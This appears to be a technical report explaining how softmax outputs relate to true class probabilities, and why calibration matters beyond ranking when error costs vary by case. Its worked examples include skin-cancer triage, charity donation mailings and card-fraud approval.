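# Softmax Outputs, Class Probabilities and Decisions When Error Costs Differ from Case to Case

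## What is a class-membership probability, and what does a network output?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It might label a photograph of skin "malignant" or "benign", a card payment "fraud" or "genuine", or a past donor "will give again" or "will not". Many classifiers today are deep neural networks, which perform a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps using weights learned from cases with known classes. The last step is usually the softmax function, which produces one positive number for each class, and the numbers add up to one. They look like probabilities, and people often use them as such. Someone who only wants the most likely class can ignore whether this is justified, but it matters to anyone who has to weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy, and even more to a bank, where the cost of a mistake differs from payment to payment.

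A rig of cameras photographs a patient's whole skin, and software cuts out a 15-millimetre square around a dark spot. The spot may be a melanoma (a cancer of the pigment cells) or an ordinary mole. What is the probability that it is malignant?

### A fact about a population

The class-membership probability, written P(y|x), is the probability that a case with features x belongs to class y. The features x are everything the classifier receives about the case, which for a skin spot means the pixels and perhaps the patient's age and the spot's place on the body. If y is "malignant", P(y|x) is the fraction of spots that are malignant among all those in some population that share x. A single spot is either malignant or not, and a biopsy can settle which, so a probability such as 0.1 makes sense only in relation to other spots.

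The probability that a case belongs to a class depends on the population it comes from. *Multi-class Skin Cancer Classification Architecture Based on Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) reports that HAM10000, a collection of skin images, holds 1,113 melanomas among 10,015 pictures, or about one in nine. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports 99 melanomas among 370,704 spots, or one in 3,744, in the final test set of a 2024 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The rates differ because the images were selected differently. HAM10000 consists of dermoscopy images, close-ups through a lighted magnifier, which dermatologists mostly take of spots that already worry them. The competition used whole-body photographs, which also show unremarkable spots. *The SLICE-3D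 dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection bias in dermoscopy collections and presents the competition's training data, which were built to avoid it. The base rate, the share of a population that belongs to the class, differs more than four-hundredfold between the two collections, so two spots that look much the same can have very different probabilities of being melanoma if they come from different collections.

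The choice of features matters as much. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam dies within twelve months. A statistician picks some variables, say age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, finds the people in the records who match Sam on all of them, and takes the frequency of death in that group as Sam's risk. Different variables give Sam a different risk. Adding more variables doesn't obviously lead to his real risk, since the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews cases in which valid medical methods, each using different risk factors, gave the same person remarkably different risks. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability, even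 the one-in-six of a fair die, depends on somebody's decision about which details of a situation to include and which to leave out.

A mole that looks harmless alone may be suspicious because it resembles none of the patient's other moles, which dermatologists call the "ugly duckling sign". An image cropped to the one mole leaves out this information, so P(y|x) for the same mole may go up if x also includes the patient's other moles.

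P(y|x) still has a definite value once the population and the features are fixed, so two people who give different values can't both be right. But nobody can look that value up. Hardly any two photographs agree in every pixel, so there is no group of identical images in which to count cancers. The "share among cases with the same x" is therefore an idealisation, the frequency that an endless supply of such cases would show.

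### From pixels to softmax

The network's earlier layers turn the image's pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the learned features, which respond to things like edges, colours and textures. For each class, the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight specific to that class, then adds up the results and a constant. This sum is the class's logit, an unbounded score that can be negative.

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* uses three logits as its running example: 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Let them belong to melanoma, mole and benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K,

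output for class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09, so the outputs are 0.21 for melanoma, 0.69 for mole and 0.10 for keratosis. The predicted class is usually the one with the largest output, which here is "mole". Exponentiation keeps the order of the logits, so picking the largest logit gives the same prediction without computing softmax.

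Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the outputs unchanged. The mole logit is 1.2 higher than the melanoma logit, so the mole output is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times the melanoma output, whatever the third logit is. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit of the class in question minus the logit of the other. A network with only the melanoma and mole classes, and the same two logits, would output 0.23 for melanoma.

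The largest softmax output for a case, here 0.69, is its confidence. A doctor deciding on a biopsy cares about the 0.21 rather than the confidence.

### What the training loss rewards

Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Any relation between the outputs and the frequencies of cancer has to come from training, which usually adjusts the weights to make the average cross-entropy loss small. The loss for each case is minus the logarithm of the output for the true class. For the outputs above, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, if the spot turns out to be a mole, and about 1.6 if it turns out to be a melanoma. The loss grows without limit as the output for the true class goes to zero, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

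Because of that penalty, a network's average loss is lowest when its outputs match the true class frequencies. Suppose that of all the spots sharing certain features, 60% are moles and 40% are melanomas. A network that gives mole 0.9 has an average loss on them of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, about 0.98. Giving 0.5 lowers the average to 0.69, and giving 0.6 lowers it to its minimum of 0.67. The same holds for any number of classes and any true frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard result that the expected loss is lowest if and only if the outputs recover the true conditional distribution, P(y|x). *Introducing Conceptual Geological Information into Bayesian Tomographic Imaging* (2022) credits Richard and Lippmann with a 1991 proof for both squared error and cross-entropy, provided the network has enough weights.

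The argument for reading softmax outputs as probabilities has merit, but it depends on several assumptions. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) lists an unrestricted class of models and infinite data, and adds that in practice the mismatch between outputs and true probabilities may be high, especially for more complex models. Even at the minimum of the loss, the outputs match P(y|x) only for the training population. A network that reached the minimum on HAM10000 would have learned probabilities for a population in which one photographed spot in nine is a melanoma.

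### Ranking, calibration and the probability itself

"Good probabilities" can refer to three different properties of a classifier's outputs. We write s(x) for the score that the classifier gives a case x for the class "malignant".

**Correct ranking** requires only that, for any two cases, s(x₁) > s(x₂) whenever P(y|x₁) > P(y|x₂). Nobody knows the true probabilities, so testers use outcomes. The standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn malignant case scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

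A score is **calibrated** if P(y | s(x) = s) = s for every value s that it takes. Among cases given a calibrated score of 0.8, about 80% are malignant. The condition applies to groups of cases with the same score, regardless of their features.

**Equality with the class-membership probability** is the demanding one: s(x) = P(y|x) for every x.

An invented example of ten lesions shows the difference between a class-membership probability and a network's output. Five of the lesions have features that give a 100% probability of malignancy, and the other five have features that give a 20% probability. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the same proportions for a group of patients with a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6.

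| Lesions | Outcome | True probability given x | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | malignant | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 6 | malignant | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| 7 to 10 | benign | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

Output A ranks the lesions correctly, since every lesion of the dangerous kind scores above every lesion of the milder kind. But it is badly calibrated, because only one of the five lesions given 0.70 is malignant. Höltgen takes the basic meaning of calibration to be that the predictions for a set of cases should add up to the number of events. Output A fails even this test, the loosest one, because its predictions add up to 8.45 and there are six cancers.

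Output B is calibrated because six of the ten lesions it gave 0.6 are malignant. But 0.6 is not the right probability for any of the ten, and the output is the same for all of them. Dawid describes a weather forecaster who is also calibrated without distinguishing one day from another, because he lives where it rains on half the days and announces a 50% chance of rain every evening.

An output equal to P(y|x) ranks cases correctly and is calibrated. Neither of these two properties implies the other, as outputs A and B show, but together they imply that the output equals P(y|x). If an output ranks correctly in the strict sense above, two cases with the same score must have the same P(y|x), because otherwise their scores would differ. The frequency of the class among cases with the same score is then the probability for each of them, and calibration makes the score equal to that frequency.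 Real outputs differ from P(y|x) because their ranking, their calibration, or both are imperfect.

The competition on skin spots shows that a model can rank cases well even when its scores are not usable as probabilities. The winning model had an AUC of 0.967 for telling cancers from other spots (a version restricted to the cropped images had 0.922). In Kurtansky and colleagues' account of the results, its scores for all the spots on the 91 patients who had a melanoma averaged 0.465. If those scores were probabilities, nearly half of these patients' spots would be cancerous, but the entire test set of 370,704 spots contained only 342 cancers. The organisers graded only the ranking, so contestants had no reason to make their scores match probabilities, and the final scores came from decision trees that combined the outputs of several networks with patient data.

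The same mistake can happen with ordinary models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk despite its slightly higher AUC. At the customary cut-off of a 20% risk, using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while using NICE Framingham would select 206.

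Papers name the forms of calibration inconsistently. Van Calster and colleagues call the grouped property "moderate" calibration and reserve "strong" calibration for a risk that is right for every combination of predictors, a goal they describe as utopic. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation*, use "complete" calibration for equality with P(y|x). For Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, the strongest form is "auto-calibration", which still conditions only on the forecast, so output B has it. A model described as having the strongest form of calibration may therefore still be wrong for individual feature values. Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected passages from the literature that confuse "calibrated" with "equal to the true probability", and they partly blame some plain-English definitions of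 calibration. This report uses "calibrated" only for the grouped property.

### Seeing miscalibration

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. In the version that Guo and colleagues describe, the analyst sorts cases into bins by confidence, for instance 0.6 to 0.7, and computes each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, meaning the share of cases for which the predicted class was the true one. The analyst then plots each bin as a point or bar, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error, covered later, summarizes the gaps between confidence and accuracy in a single number. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few cases.

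A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Output A in the table is overconfident. Its prediction is "malignant" for all ten lesions, with an average confidence of 0.845, but only six of the ten predictions are correct. On the diagram, the bin at a confidence of 0.70 would be far below the diagonal, at an accuracy of 0.20. Output B would appear as a single point exactly on the diagonal, so it would look perfectly calibrated.

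*Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) shows 15-bin reliability diagrams for a skin-lesion network before and after a correction that divides all logits by one fitted number, the temperature. The best fit was about 2.5. A temperature above one pulls the outputs towards each other, so a value of 2.5 implies that the original outputs were much too extreme. Dividing the three logits from earlier by 2.5 would lower the mole's output from 0.69 to 0.48 and raise the melanoma's from 0.21 to 0.30.

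Confidence diagrams check only the largest output, so they can miss errors in the other outputs when there are more than two classes. Resin and colleagues give an example in which a forecast assigns three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The confidence of 0.4 is correct, so the diagram shows no error, even though the forecast fails to identify the most common class and gives the rarest one three times its true frequency. If the second class were melanoma, the probability the doctor needs would be wrong. These errors can be checked by drawing a separate diagram for each class, which plots the output for that class against how often the class occurs. Resin and colleagues call the property that these diagrams check class-wise calibration. It is the relevant property when the class with high error costs is often not the most likely one,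 and melanoma hardly ever is.

Even a full set of such diagrams shows no fault in output B. It therefore matters which of the three properties a decision needs (the right order, the right frequencies or the right probability for the case at hand) and which of them trained networks supply.

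## When is a correct ranking enough for a decision, and when is it not?

A doctor who removes every mole with a melanoma probability above one in a hundred will remove many harmless moles. This may still be the right policy, because a missed melanoma is much worse than a small scar. The costs of the two mistakes determine how probable melanoma must be to justify removing a mole. A classifier that ranks the cases correctly is enough if these costs are the same for every case, but usually not if they differ from case to case.

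### The expected-cost rule

A cost matrix is a table of the cost of each decision under each true class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, writes c_ij for the cost of predicting class i when the truth is class j. "Predicting" a class means acting as if it were the true one, so predicting "malignant" means taking a biopsy. The expected cost of predicting i for a case with features x is

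L(x, i) = Σ_j P(j|x) · c_ij,

and the best decision is the one for which this sum is smallest.

Suppose the softmax outputs from the earlier skin example, 0.21 for melanoma, 0.69 for mole and 0.10 for keratosis, are the true probabilities. Suppose also that a needless biopsy costs 1, a missed melanoma costs 99 and a correct decision costs nothing. Leaving the spot alone then has an expected cost of 0.21 × 99, or about 20.8. A biopsy has a far lower expected cost, 0.79 × 1 = 0.79, even though a mole is more than three times as likely as melanoma.

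With two classes, the rule reduces to a single threshold. Let class 1 be the one the classifier is looking for, class 0 the other, and p the probability P(1|x). Predicting class 1 is optimal when

(1 − p)·c10 + p·c11 ≤ (1 − p)·c00 + p·c01.

Collecting the terms gives (1 − p)(c10 − c00) ≤ p(c01 − c11). The difference c10 − c00 is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly leaving the case alone, and c01 − c11 is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct detection. The two sides are equal at the decision threshold

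p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11).

If correct decisions cost nothing and the two errors cost the same, p* is 0.5, so the decision is to choose the more likely class. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, p* is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, gives a lending example with a similar cost ratio. A loan to someone who defaults costs 1,000, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs 10, so the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 10/1,010, just under 0.01.

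Multiplying every entry of the matrix by the same positive number leaves p* unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether a bank counts in dollars or cents. Adding the same number to every entry also leaves p* unchanged. As Elkan points out, the decision depends on only one number computed from the matrix's four entries.

### Which cost matrices make sense?

Elkan's two "reasonableness" conditions, c10 > c00 and c01 > c11, require a wrong label to cost more than the right one, whichever class is true. If only the first fails, flagging a healthy case costs no more than leaving it alone, so the best policy is to flag everybody, and no classifier is needed. If only the second fails, the best policy is to flag nobody. With more than two classes, a decision is never needed if it costs at least as much as some other decision under every true class.

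A matrix can meet both conditions and still be incoherent. Elkan's example comes with the German credit data, a well-known set of loan applications:

| Decision | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

The 5 is the lost principal and the 1 is the profit that the bank misses by refusing a good customer. But a refused applicant receives no money, so the bank's cash flow is the same whether or not that person would have repaid. Elkan concludes that the two entries in the "refuse" row must be equal in any economically reasonable matrix.

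He checks this with a small calculation. Suppose the bank has one customer of each of the four kinds. It earns 1 on the good loan, loses 5 on the bad one and has no cash flow from the two refusals, so its assets fall by 4. If instead all four customers borrow and repay, its assets rise by 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, which differ by only 6.

The flaw distorts only totals that compare different groups of applicants, and the decision for each applicant is still right. A coherent matrix would have 0 and 0 for refusing, 5 for a loan that defaults and −1 for a loan that is repaid, since a gain is a negative cost. Both matrices give a threshold for refusing of 1/6, because the original only adds 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column, which raises the expected cost of both decisions equally. A more serious mistake is to count the same profit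 twice, by entering the forgone profit as a cost of 1 and the earned profit as −1. The threshold then rises to 2/7, and the bank will grant some loans that lose money on average. Elkan recommends working with benefits instead of costs and measuring all of them from the bank's position before the decision, which makes this mistake harder to make.

Software documentation still uses the German credit costs. A worked example for scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, uses the five-to-one ratio, and the tutorial for mlr, an R package, includes the matrix with a note that Elkan considers it unreasonable.

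### What the ranking leaves out

The threshold p* is a probability, so comparing a score with it makes sense only if the score is also a probability. A ranking carries less information than probabilities do. If g is an increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, then replacing every score s(x) with g(s(x)) can change the scores but keeps their order. Squaring, for example, turns scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.81, 0.04 and 0.01.

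The AUC also stays the same, because it depends only on which of two cases scores higher, and g never changes that. The whole ROC curve is unchanged too. It plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The cases with s(x) ≥ t are exactly the cases with g(s(x)) ≥ g(t), so every point on the old curve is also on the new one.

The AUC is therefore the same whether a model outputs a probability or its square. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of how a model would perform if it were ideally calibrated, whatever its actual outputs are. This is how the NICE Framingham formula could have a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 and still select almost twice as many men for treatment.

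### With fixed costs, one tuned cut-off is enough

Someone who only has to make decisions may not need the scores to be probabilities. Suppose the score is some unknown increasing function f of the true probability, s = f(p). Then p ≥ p* exactly when s ≥ f(p*), so a single cut-off, f(p*), separates the cases that call for action from the rest. One can find it without knowing f by sorting held-out cases with known outcomes by score, adding up the cost of the misses and false alarms at each possible cut-off, and choosing the cut-off with the lowest total.

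In the invented table of ten lesions, output A gave 0.99 to the five certain cancers and 0.70 to the other five lesions, whose true probability was 0.2. Suppose that a needless biopsy costs 1 and a missed cancer costs 3, so p* is 0.25. A doctor who treats the scores as probabilities will biopsy all ten lesions, including four that are harmless, at a total cost of 4. A doctor who tunes the cut-off will place it between 0.70 and 0.99, biopsy five lesions and miss one cancer, at a cost of 3. Output B was perfectly calibrated but gave every lesion 0.6, so the doctor can only biopsy all of them or none. Biopsying all has the lower cost, which is again 4. Output A supports better decisions here despite its poor calibration, because it ranks the lesions and output B doesn't.

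Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2010) argue in *Risk minimization, probability elicitation, and cost-sensitive SVMs* that calibration can't improve cost-sensitive decisions. They write about support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output reflects how far a case lies from a boundary between the classes. They reason that calibration methods pass this output through an increasing one-to-one function, so varying the cut-off before the function gives the same ROC curve as varying it after.

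For fixed costs the objection is correct. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier discussed below, tends to rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, so Elkan recommends finding its cut-off empirically. A tuned cut-off may also beat the theoretical threshold. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding* shows this for the German credit task with costs of 3 and 1. The theoretical threshold for predicting that a customer is good is 3/4, but for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the cut-off with the lowest cost in cross-validation was far from it. According to the slides, such gaps arise from finite data or the wrong type of model.

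According to Flores and colleagues, scores need to meet only two conditions to support decisions at a fixed threshold c. The class must make up more than a share c of the cases that score above c, and less than a share c of the cases that score below it. The scores can otherwise be wrong. But this works only while the cost ratio stays the same. Suppose that a clinic decides a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times. Its threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The clinic can't work out the new cut-off, f(0.05), from the old one, f(0.01), so it has to tune again on the held-out cases. Retuning is a small nuisance if the costs change once a year.

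### When every case has its own threshold

For a bank, the costs of errors differ from payment to payment. Error costs are example-dependent if they differ between individual cases and not only between classes. In the notation above, each entry of the cost matrix then becomes a function of the case, c_ij(x), and so does the threshold, p*(x).

Hollmen, Skubacz and Taniguchi (2000), in *Input dependent misclassification costs for cost-sensitive classifiers*, gave an early definition of costs that vary by case, using telephone fraud. Missing a fraudster costs the operator the price of that day's calls, x. Questioning an honest customer costs a fixed 1 for the inquiry plus a thousandth of x for the annoyance. By Elkan's formula, the operator should question a customer once the probability of fraud reaches about 0.09 if the day's calls cost 10, or about 0.011 if they cost 100.

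Costs that differ from case to case can be estimated even when they aren't recorded in money. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, define the cost of a mistake as the difference in reward between the right action and the wrong one. For online comments that several people have labelled as toxic or not, they base the cost on the logarithm of the ratio between the two vote counts, after adding one to each. Misjudging a comment on which ten people agreed then costs about seven times as much as misjudging one on which they split six to four. One of their models got 5.3% of the comments wrong, but those errors made up only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most of them were on borderline comments. Costs of this kind are mainly useful for evaluating a classifier afterwards, since the votes, unlike the amount of a payment, aren't available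 when it has to decide.

Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, use example-dependent costs to argue that a ranking isn't enough. Their example is a charity that asks past donors for another gift. Each letter costs $0.68. If person i would give y(i) dollars when they give at all, a letter brings in P(donate|i) · y(i) on average, so the charity should write if and only if

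P(donate|i) > 0.68 / y(i).

The threshold is 0.136 for someone who would give $5 and 0.0136 for someone who would give $50, so a charity with thousands of donors may face thousands of different thresholds.

Knowing who is more likely to give isn't enough to decide who should get a letter. Suppose Ann has an 8% chance of giving $5 and Bob has a 3% chance of giving $50. A letter to Ann brings in 40 cents on average, less than it costs to send, while a letter to Bob brings in $1.50. Any single probability cut-off that selects Bob also selects Ann.

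To combine its scores correctly with the gift amounts, the charity needs them to be calibrated. Zadrozny and Elkan consider a score that is an unknown function f of the true probability. Comparing this score with 0.68 / y(i) is correct for every threshold only if f is the identity function, meaning that the score already is the probability. If the charity knew f, it could compare the score with f(0.68 / y(i)) instead. But to know f at every threshold, it would have to find out which probability each score stands for, which is calibration.

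Changing the scores from f(p) to p changes which people are above their own thresholds, and so who gets a letter. The ROC curve doesn't show this change. As Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos say, applying an increasing function to the scores leaves the curve the same, but each point on the curve describes what happens when all cases face the same cut-off, and here they don't.

Scores proportional to the true probabilities would also be enough. If every score were twice the true probability, the charity could multiply each score by the expected gift, sort people by the product, and tune one cut-off on held-out data. The cut-off would be $1.36, and all the decisions would be right. But a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a constant ratio, and a classifier that doubles small probabilities can't double those above one half.

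A bank might also sort its payments into bands by amount and tune a separate cut-off in each. With enough data, this would work well. It in effect measures f at a handful of points, using only the cases in one band for each point. Because fraud is rare, narrow bands soon contain too few frauds to tune on.

### A card payment

Elkan's own example of varying costs is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. He gives the benefits for the bank, so larger numbers are better:

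| Decision | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

The bank is liable for fraud, so approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount. Approving a legitimate one earns 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one may prevent further fraud and help catch the criminal.

Let p be the probability of fraud. Refusing brings 20p − 20(1 − p), which is 40p − 20. Approving brings 0.02x(1 − p) − xp, which is 0.02x − 1.02xp. Approving is better when 0.02x − 1.02xp > 40p − 20, and solving for p gives

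p < (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should approve a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is below 0.40, a $100 payment if it is below 0.155, and a $1,000 payment if it is below 0.038.

The best decisions may contradict the ranking. For example, a bank might have to decide on a $10 payment with a 30% probability of fraud and a $1,000 payment with a 10% probability. Approving the small payment loses $2.86 on average, compared with $8 for refusing it, while approving the large one loses $82 on average, compared with $16 for refusing it. The bank should therefore approve the small payment and refuse the large one, even though the small one is three times as likely to be fraudulent.

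Suppose the bank's classifier ranks payments perfectly, but its score is the square root of the true probability. A $1,000 payment with a 1% probability of fraud gets a score of 0.1. This is above the cut-off of 0.038, so a bank that reads the score as a probability refuses the payment and loses $19.60 on average, when approving it would have earned $9.80. The right cut-offs for this score are 0.63 at $10, 0.39 at $100 and 0.19 at $1,000. The bank can't work these out from the ranking alone, even though no classifier could have a higher AUC.

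The bank doesn't need good probabilities everywhere, though. Its threshold approaches 0.5 for very small payments and 0.02/1.02, about 0.0196, for very large ones. A score of 0.9 for a payment whose true probability of fraud is 0.6 does no harm, because the bank should refuse the payment either way. Flores and colleagues make a similar point that clinics unsure of their patients' base rate need calibrated scores only within the band where the threshold may fall. For Elkan's bank, this band runs from about 0.02 to 0.5, and its lower end matters most because very few payments are fraudulent.

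*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) uses a simpler cost table. Stopping a bank transfer costs a fixed €10 in administration, and missing a fraud costs the amount transferred. A €1,000 transfer with a 10% probability of fraud has an expected loss of €100 if it goes through, so it is worth stopping even though it is probably legitimate. The threshold probability is €10 divided by the amount transferred, which has the same form as the charity's rule.

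### The donation experiment

Zadrozny and Elkan tested their argument on data from a real charity appeal, which the 1998 KDD conference on data mining had used for a contest. According to the contest documentation from UCI (1998), Paralyzed Veterans of America had sent the appeal to 3.5 million past donors. The contest's test set covered 96,367 of them. The official results, as published by KDnuggets, show that 4,873 of these people, about 5%, gave a total of $76,090. Mailing everyone in the test set cost $65,530, which left a profit of $10,560.

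Zadrozny and Elkan trained several classifiers on another 95,412 records and used each one to decide who in the test set should get a letter. They estimated each person's gift, y(i), with one simple regression and kept these estimates fixed, so the methods differed only in the probability they supplied. Their profits included the following:

| Probability given to each person | Profit on the test set |
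|---|---|
| Zero (write to nobody) | $0 |
| Raw naive Bayes score | $9,531 |
| One (write to everybody) | $10,560 |
| The base rate, about 0.05 | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes score after binning | $14,642 |

Naive Bayes treats a person's features as independent of each other within each class, but features usually overlap. Someone who gives often has probably also given recently, and naive Bayes counts both facts in full. Its scores therefore tend to be too close to zero or one. They still usually rank people well, and in this experiment Zadrozny and Elkan found the ranking excellent on both the training and the test set. Binning corrects the scores by replacing each one with the share of actual donors among training cases with similar scores.

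Comparing the raw and the binned scores isolates the effect of more accurate probabilities. Both sets of scores come from the same classifier and put people in nearly the same order. The binned scores lose a little of that order because everyone in each of the ten bins gets the same probability. Yet profit was $5,111, or 54%, higher with the binned scores, so the gain can't come from a better ranking.

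Treating the raw scores as probabilities also earned the charity $1,029 less than writing to everybody, even though the scores ranked people well. Scores that are too high lead the charity to write to people who give little, and scores that are too low lead it to skip people who rarely give but give a lot when they do.

Using the base rate earned $1,692 more than writing to everybody, without predicting who will give. Every person gets the same probability, so there is no ranking by probability. The charity writes to those whose estimated gift is above about $13.40, the amount at which a 5% chance of a gift covers the cost of the letter. The $1,692 therefore measures the value of letting the threshold depend on the person. Binned naive Bayes earned another $2,390, which measures what individual probabilities add once the charity already takes the gifts into account.

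A standard decision tree earns zero in the table, the same as a policy of writing to nobody. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the usual training procedure removes questions that don't improve accuracy. Here it removed all of them. The remaining tree predicts "no gift" for everyone, so it is right about 95% of the time but selects nobody to write to.

Zadrozny and Elkan warn that little can be concluded about statistical significance from one training set and one test set. The official results give the standard deviation of the profit per person as $4.73, which suggests, as a rough estimate, that the difference in profit between any two mailing policies on a test set of this size should have a standard error of at most about $1,470. The gain of $5,111 from binning is about 3.5 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains of $1,692 from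 using the base rate and $2,390 from individual probabilities are less secure, at slightly more than one and about 1.6 times that figure, respectively. The true standard errors may be smaller, because two policies usually agree about many people.

Zadrozny and Elkan repeated part of the comparison on a second data set, from the CoIL contest. The data had no cost information, so they could compare only the squared errors of the probabilities. Raw naive Bayes again had a larger error than giving everyone the base rate (0.134 against 0.112), and binned naive Bayes had the smallest, at 0.107.

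The profit of $14,642 is close to the contest winner's $14,712, but the two aren't quite comparable. Zadrozny and Elkan chose their seven input fields with the help of a later winning entry on the same data. Part of their profit also came from the gift estimates, which required a separate model because nobody knows in advance what a person will give. Their companion report, *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001), deals with that problem.

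### How much does a single cut-off lose?

The donation experiment shows what happens when someone takes badly calibrated scores at face value. It doesn't include raw naive Bayes scores with a single cut-off tuned for profit, which Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos's argument would suggest. That policy, which relies only on the ranking, can't be ideal when thresholds differ from case to case, but it might have recovered much of the lost profit.

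Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Decision*, trained a network on simulated card transactions. About 0.11% of the transactions in the test set were fraudulent. The network takes a customer's recent transactions as input and ends in a softmax over the labels "fraud" and "not fraud". The costs depend on the size of each payment, and the results are in units of benefit per 1,000 decisions. Letting every payment through scored 0.19, and perfect foresight would have scored 1.58. The network scored 1.173 with a separate threshold for each payment and 1.15 with the best single threshold for all payments.

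The loss from using one cut-off was therefore only about 2%, because the thresholds vary little among the payments where mistakes are expensive. In the cost table, which puts the stakes of a payment on a scale from zero to one, the threshold falls only from 0.072 to 0.049 as the stakes rise from 0.5 to 1. Small payments have much higher thresholds, but mistakes on them cost little. In Elkan's example, by contrast, the threshold falls by a factor of ten between $10 and $1,000. How much a bank gains from separate thresholds depends on how widely they vary among payments where mistakes are expensive, and a bank can check this from its own costs before it works on calibration.

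In the same study, a model with a better AUC made worse decisions. Golgoon and colleagues trained a version of the network that gave frauds extra weight in the loss, to make up for their rarity. Its AUC was 0.985, compared with 0.972 for the ordinary version. But the extra weight inflated its fraud probabilities, and with the per-payment thresholds it blocked 2.4% of all payments instead of 0.12%. Its score was −0.76, well below the result of letting everything through. Golgoon and colleagues didn't try to correct the inflated probabilities, so the result shows how harmful it was to use them as they were, but we don't know how good the model's decisions could have been.

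The ordinary version's outputs were already close to calibrated, and the best of three corrections raised its score from 1.173 to 1.204. A version trained further on the costs themselves reached 1.257, although its calibration was worse than the original's. It was better at placing frauds near the top of the ranking, which no increasing function of the original scores could have achieved. These results come from one simulated data set, but the reasoning is general. Once the probabilities are roughly right, the remaining losses come mostly from frauds that score lower than genuine payments, and calibration doesn't change that order.

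## Does softmax turn scores into probabilities?

People who distrust a network's probabilities often blame softmax itself. They are mostly wrong to say that it inflates probabilities, as *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) does when it complains that softmax "squashes" the network's scores and is "notorious with inflating the probability of the predicted class" because of its exponentials. In work on skin lesions, *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (2023) objects that softmax gives a single estimate for each class without showing how uncertain that estimate is. This objection has more merit, especially for inputs unlike the training data.

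### What softmax guarantees

Neural networks around 1990 usually had a separate sigmoid for each class, so each output was between zero and one, but the outputs didn't have to sum to one. Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, proposed leaving such a network unchanged and estimating the probabilities afterwards with ordinary statistics. The speech researcher John Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, instead designed an output layer whose values always sum to one. He called its function softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the maximum.

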